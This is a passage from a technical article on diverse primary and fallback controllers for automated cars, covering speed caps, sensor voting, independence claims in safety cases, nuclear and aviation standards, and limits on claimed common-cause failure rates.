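| 0.2 | 12.9 m/s (46 km/h) |
| 0.1 | 9.2 m/s (33 km/h) |

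If the car slows down enough for the fallback to work on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, a 10 km drive takes about 13 minutes instead of just over 8. The car could instead stay at 20 m/s and engage the fallback at about 106 m, but this requires a sensor that is reliable at that range and causes more needless braking. Some real products have speed limits of this kind. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which operates only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h.

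The friction estimate lets the car go faster when the road allows it. The car occasionally brakes for a moment at 3 m/s² and measures the slip, which is the difference between its true speed and its wheel speed, divided by its true speed. If the slip stays small, the road has supplied a friction coefficient of at least 3/9.81 ≈ 0.31, so the cap can rise to 15.7 m/s. Raising the cap back to 20 m/s would require a test at 4.9 m/s², which would feel to passengers like an emergency stop.

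The car gets its true speed from radar, which measures speed relative to stationary objects. The test also needs the right wheel diameter, which Werling and colleagues note is quite uncertain just after the car starts. If the tyres are 2% larger than the value the computer uses, the test shows an extra 2% of slip and could raise false alarms. Worn tyres could hide some real slip.

The test can't detect ice further ahead, so the cap stays at 12.9 m/s whenever the temperature is near freezing. In warmer weather, the higher cap rests on the assumption that the road ahead is about as good as the road just tested.

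With the cap at 12.9 m/s, the five events that originally defeated both controllers have these effects:

| Event | Guarantees void in the original car | Guarantees void in the redesigned car |
|---|---|---|
| Ice, friction 0.2 | Both | Primary only |
| Overheated brakes, at most 4 m/s² | Both | Primary only |
| Mud on the primary's range sensor | Both | Primary only |
| Supply voltage drops to 7 V | Both | Both |
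| Obstacle rolls towards the car at 2 m/s | Both | Both |

The speed cap also works with the overheated brakes, because the fallback now needs only 1.96 m/s² of deceleration from them. A second battery would protect against the voltage drop. Avoiding the rolling obstacle would require lowering the cap to about 11 m/s, because the car takes over six seconds to stop on ice and the obstacle keeps approaching during that time.

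Several shared assumptions remain:

- The brakes and tyres work. Törngren and colleagues also treat brakes, steering and power as resources that both channels share. They assume that designers can make most of these tolerate faults, but not a flat tyre.
- The friction coefficient is at least 0.2. At 0.1 both guarantees are void, although the car would hit the obstacle at about 8.8 m/s instead of 17.7, with a quarter of the energy.
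- No event blinds both range sensors. Packed snow across the front of the car might.
- The specification describes the obstacles that the car will meet.

The redesign also adds a dependency. The radar supplies both the fallback's range reading and the speed for the slip test, so one radar fault could delay braking and cause the test to miss a slippery road.

### When different channels disagree

The main argument against diversity is that very different channels disagree more often. A radar may report a metal plate that the lidar does not, and the car then has to choose between the two readings. Törngren and colleagues raise this problem for any design with two different active channels. They also warn that a simpler, more defensive backup could create new hazards, because a false alarm could stop the car in a tunnel or the fast lane. They want the two channels' designs to be coherent enough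 that the backup takes over whenever it is needed and only then.

Coordination between the two controllers can also make the backup dependent on the primary again. In their design, the backup reads the primary's list of nearby objects, its planned path and its self-diagnosis. These help the backup detect errors, but it must still be able to stop the car if all three are wrong.

The number of false alarms depends on how the car combines its sensors. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1% of real obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1% of clear situations:

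| Brake if | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two does | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two do | 2% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Werling and colleagues say that two-out-of-three voting between camera, lidar and radar is often a suitable compromise, because one wrong sensor can't cause a miss or a false alarm. Their example assumes that the sensors fail independently, but fog can blind both the camera and the lidar.

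A second channel is useful because it can disagree with the first. If the fallback's radar always agreed with the primary's sensor, it would also agree when that sensor was muddy. A designer can settle many disagreements by checking which channel's assumptions hold, instead of counting votes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) points out that redundancy alone doesn't establish which perception path is right. The car in that paper switches from learned perception to simple lidar geometry when a monitor detects an object unlike those in the training data. If the monitor misses such an object, the car keeps using learned perception.

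If the car can't tell which channel is right, it should usually follow the more cautious one, as long as a false alarm does little harm. A false alarm in a reactor causes an unnecessary shutdown, but in a car it can cause a rear-end collision, so the designer has to compare the risk of braking needlessly with the risk of failing to brake when necessary. Suppose that over some distance a diverse fallback prevents ten collisions but brakes needlessly 2,000 times. If 1 in 1,000 of those stops causes a collision of similar severity, the fallback causes two collisions. At 1 in 200, it causes ten, as many as it prevents. Releasing the throttle first, and braking hard only when the remaining distance requires it, would make needless stops less dangerous while keeping the second sensor.

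## Argue the independence claim in a safety case

The redesigned car's fallback can survive three events that used to defeat both controllers. The designer now has to convince people outside the design team of this, usually with a safety case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the UK nuclear regulator's draft guidance for its inspectors, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies an installation's safety at each stage of its life.

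The argument links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. Bloomfield and colleagues also record two kinds of defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. For example, if the claim is that friction on the car's roads never drops below 0.2, a measurement of 0.1 would be a rebutting defeater, and learning that the friction survey took place in summer would be an undercutting one.

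ONR points out that even a good document can make a plant safe only if someone carries out what it requires. If the car's safety case depends on a speed cap, the cap has to be in the software that ships.

### Name the event and the assumption that survives it

Separate development teams are evidence against shared programming mistakes, and the safety case should use them only for that. It is a weak argument to say that two controllers will not fail together because different teams wrote them in different languages. An icy road is slippery for both controllers, regardless of who wrote the code. Without specifying an event, the argument also gives a reviewer nothing to check.

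A stronger argument is: "Mud can make the primary's range sensor read 10 m too long. The fallback's radar is in a different place and reads at most 0.5 m too long when the range sensor is muddy. The monitor uses the shorter reading, so the fallback engages at a true gap of at least 44.5 m." This argument could still be wrong, but a reviewer can see how to test it.

For the redesigned car, the full claim is that at speeds up to 12.9 m/s, the fallback can stop the car before a stationary obstacle during any of three events:

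| Event | Primary's assumption that fails | Fallback's assumption that survives | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, friction 0.2 | Friction is at least 0.7 | Full braking slows the car by at least 1.96 m/s² | Stops on an ice track, winter friction survey | A road with friction of 0.1 |
| Overheated brakes, at most 4 m/s² | Brakes can slow the car by 6.9 m/s² | Full braking slows the car by at least 1.96 m/s² | Repeated stops with hot brakes and a full load | Brakes that fade further on a long descent |
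| Mud on the primary's range sensor | Reading is at most 2 m too long | Radar reads at most 0.5 m too long | Readings from both sensors with mud on one, separate calibration records | Slush that covers both |

The row for ice needs both the track tests, which show that the car can stop when friction is 0.2, and the survey, which shows how often friction on real roads is lower than that.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest finding defeaters by writing a counter-case, an argument meant to refute the claim. A counter-case for the car might start with an icy hill. On a 5% downhill slope with friction of 0.2, the car slows at 1.47 m/s². It needs about 57 m to stop from 12.9 m/s, plus 2.3 m for delays, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.5 m/s. The claim is therefore false as written, even if all the evidence in the table is sound.

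The designer could restrict the claim to level roads and keep the car off icy hills. Lowering the cap to 11 m/s, which is already needed for the rolling obstacle, would also work, but it would not handle both problems at once. At that speed, a 10 km drive would take about 15 minutes instead of 13.

### Decide which sharing to accept

The safety case also has to list what the controllers still share and give a reason for accepting each item. UK law requires nuclear operators to reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable, and the car's designer can apply a similar test. The designer would struggle to justify leaving out a second battery, which would deal with the voltage drop at modest cost.

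Tyres are harder to duplicate. Both controllers will depend on the same four, and the designer can justify accepting this with tyre failure records, inspections and pressure sensors. The safety case should still list a burst tyre as an event that the fallback might not be able to handle.

The safety case needs an estimate of how often friction falls below 0.2. Suppose 1% of demands are on ice, and on 1% of those friction is below 0.2. Both guarantees are then void on 1 demand in 10,000. If the primary fails on a tenth of these demands and the fallback on all of them, these demands add 10⁻⁵ to the joint failure rate. Whoever accepts that risk needs to see the figure and the data behind it. If there are no data, the car should stay off the road in conditions where such ice is likely.

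### BMW's framework

Werling and colleagues describe the safety argument behind BMW's first eyes-off system, though they chose their numbers to explain the method rather than to match the real car. One channel normally drives the car using all the sensors together. The camera, lidar and radar also each provide a separate safety check. If the car fails two or more of these checks, it switches to a fallback trajectory.

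In one example, the three sensors miss a pedestrian in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 test encounters. The framework estimates each failure probability as

(misses + 1) / (tests + 2)

so a sensor with no misses doesn't get a probability of zero. The estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching that estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so assuming independence cuts the testing by a factor of 100.

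Even slight dependence between the sensors would change the result substantially. If one in ten of the second sensor's misses coincided with a miss by the third, that pair alone would contribute 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 18 times the original total. The test recorded one miss by the second sensor and two by the third, far too few to rule this out.

The reason given for assuming independence is that the sensors work on different physical principles. The developers also train the three channels on separate data. But Werling and colleagues treat independence as a first approximation and give examples where it fails:

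- Radar and lidar software can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background.
- Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects obstacles and also makes the road slippery.
- If steering control fails on a slippery road, the fallback may not be able to brake in time either.

They solve this by including shared factors in the risk model. A factor that affects several channels should stay in the model even if its effect on each one is weak. In one example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane, and all three detection distances depend on the car's own speed and the other vehicle's position and angle.

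In simulation, that example produced about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, over seven times the rate for human drivers across all situations. Speed was the main cause, because at higher speeds all three channels detected the vehicle later and the car needed longer to stop. The remedy was to limit how much faster the car may travel than traffic in the neighbouring lanes. Like the example car's speed cap, this limit makes the fallback's task easier however well the sensors perform.

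The example leaves out errors in the car's own speed reading, which all three channels use. At 60 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 19.8 m to stop. If the speed reading is 5% too low, every channel calculates 17.9 m. All three then start braking 1.9 m too late, unless a safety margin covers the difference. An independence claim for these channels therefore needs a separate entry for the speed reading.

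### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 26262 gives safety requirements for road vehicles an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Developers can sometimes split a requirement so that two elements built to level B together satisfy a level D requirement. According to Werling and colleagues, the 2018 edition requires the elements to be sufficiently independent and each to meet the original requirement by itself.

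BMW's sensor channels don't meet the second condition, because each occasionally misses an object and only the vote among them is reliable enough, so the developers have to build every channel to the original level. Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could allow a numerical analysis of how software faults and sensor limits interact.

For aircraft, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. The function can be an off-the-shelf product not developed to aerospace standards. According to ASTM, the standard covers how to determine the safe boundaries, and the runtime assurance components must still meet design assurance requirements. Most of the burden of proof therefore moves from the primary to the monitor and the fallback. In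 the car, it also includes their inputs, such as the range readings.

Nuclear regulators pay particular attention to software faults. If an operator can't show that one programmable system is reliable enough, ONR's draft allows a second, diverse system, which lowers the reliability each one needs. The design should then make it possible to show that the two share no systematic faults, for example because they use different technologies. For the most important safety functions, ONR also wants diverse ways of detecting a fault, preferably by measuring different variables. The car's radar would only partly satisfy this, since it measures the same distance as the sensor it backs up.

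None of this lets a designer measure diversity. Ashmore and colleagues report that the aviation software standard DO-178C treats the degree of difference between two programs as usually unmeasurable, so developers normally count it as extra protection. A 2022 position paper from nuclear regulators in several countries likewise bases the choice of diversity methods on engineering judgement.

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) see nuclear, aviation and space documents converging on independent runtime checks for learned components, though the documents range from research papers to proposed rules. Their company, MSBAI, builds such systems. They argue that a model's own confidence can't serve as the check because it has the same blind spots as the model.

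### Limits on claimed probabilities

A safety case also needs an allowance for shared causes that nobody has thought of. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020), claims should generally be no better than one common-cause failure per 100,000 demands, the same figure as Littlewood and Rushby's allowance C. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. For complex or novel systems, the limit may have to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. An operator with exceptionally strong evidence can argue for a better figure.

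The 2026 draft's principle on common-cause failure is that the possibility of such failures limits a system's reliability, however many redundant copies it has. The principle contains no number. High reliability claims are credible only with measures such as diversity and physical separation. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

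The best reason for a numerical limit is that testing can't confirm very low joint failure rates. Ruling out a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 demands without a joint failure, and a reactor protection system may face only two a year. Without a limit, an analyst can multiply two modest failure rates and get a joint rate that no practical test could contradict. Ashmore and colleagues cite a US military handbook that calls for a common-mode failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in some aircraft controls, verified by fault tree and hazard analysis, although a fault tree includes only the events its author thought of.

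One objection to a fixed limit is that designers get no credit for removing a shared cause once their claim has reached the limit. The limit may also be too strict for a system with a long record. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew used manual braking to stop it about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flights with no other known case. One failure in 8.7 million flights is much better than one in 100,000, but designers could not have cited that record before those flights took place.

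For cars, the same limit may be too lenient, because a fleet faces far more demands than a reactor. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ per demand, a million cars that face 100 demands each would have about 1,000 joint failures. A car maker therefore needs a lower rate, but also needs unusually strong evidence to claim one.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can test an independence claim with these questions:

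| Question | Reject the claim if the answer is |
|---|---|
| Which events can defeat the primary but not the fallback? | "The controllers are independent," with no event named |
| Which of the fallback's assumptions survives each event? | "The fallback is simpler" |
| How do you know it survives? | Tests in normal conditions only |
| Where does the monitor get its data? | Only from the sensors or state estimate that the primary uses |
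| How often does the fallback fail when the primary has failed? | The fallback's failure rate over all demands |
| What does the test simulator share with the controllers? | The same model of the plant, with no tests on the real machine |
| What do the controllers still share? | "Nothing" |
| Where does the joint failure probability come from? | The product of two failure rates, with no evidence of independence |
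| Who tried to refute the argument? | Only the people who wrote it |
| What observation would make you withdraw the claim? | "An accident," or no answer |

"Nothing" is a bad answer to the question about sharing because both controllers at least act on the same plant.

The question of who tried to refute the argument now applies to software too. In its draft, ONR asks authors to tell readers where AI has substantially influenced a safety case. If the same language model both drew up the list of events and reviewed it, it could easily miss the same event twice.

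### Changes that reopen the argument

ONR expects operators to update a safety case after modifications, incidents, new research and changes around the site, and to review it periodically even if nothing obvious has happened. For a pair of controllers, a change matters most if it creates a new shared assumption or makes a surviving one false:

| Change | How it could undermine the car's case | What to recheck |
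|---|---|---|
| New radar firmware | A filter meant to reduce false alarms also removes stationary obstacles | Radar detection of stationary obstacles while the other sensor is muddy |
| Retrained primary | More of its failures are ones that the monitor misses | Joint failures of the whole system |
| Shared map | One wrong entry affects the primary's plan and the fallback's speed cap | The dependency graph and the effect of wrong map data |
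| Shared simulator | Developers tune both controllers to the same wrong brake delay | Stops with the real car |
| Wider operating area | The new roads are steeper or icier | The friction survey, slopes and speed cap |

A small change to one component can therefore require new evidence about the other. Updating both controllers on the same night is also risky, because one faulty release could disable both. Updating them separately, with monitored driving in between, gives the developer a chance to find the fault before it reaches the second controller.

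Monitoring after release can reveal unplanned changes. In Werling and colleagues' framework, a team analyses the fleet's automatic safety stops around the clock, and BMW can switch the system off on stretches of road where incidents cluster. These records are more likely to reveal a fallback that engages too often than one that fails to engage. The example car could also record its deceleration whenever it brakes as hard as it can. A single reliable reading below 1.96 m/s² would contradict the assumption that the fallback relies on to handle ice, and should trigger a review of the safety case even if the car stopped in time.
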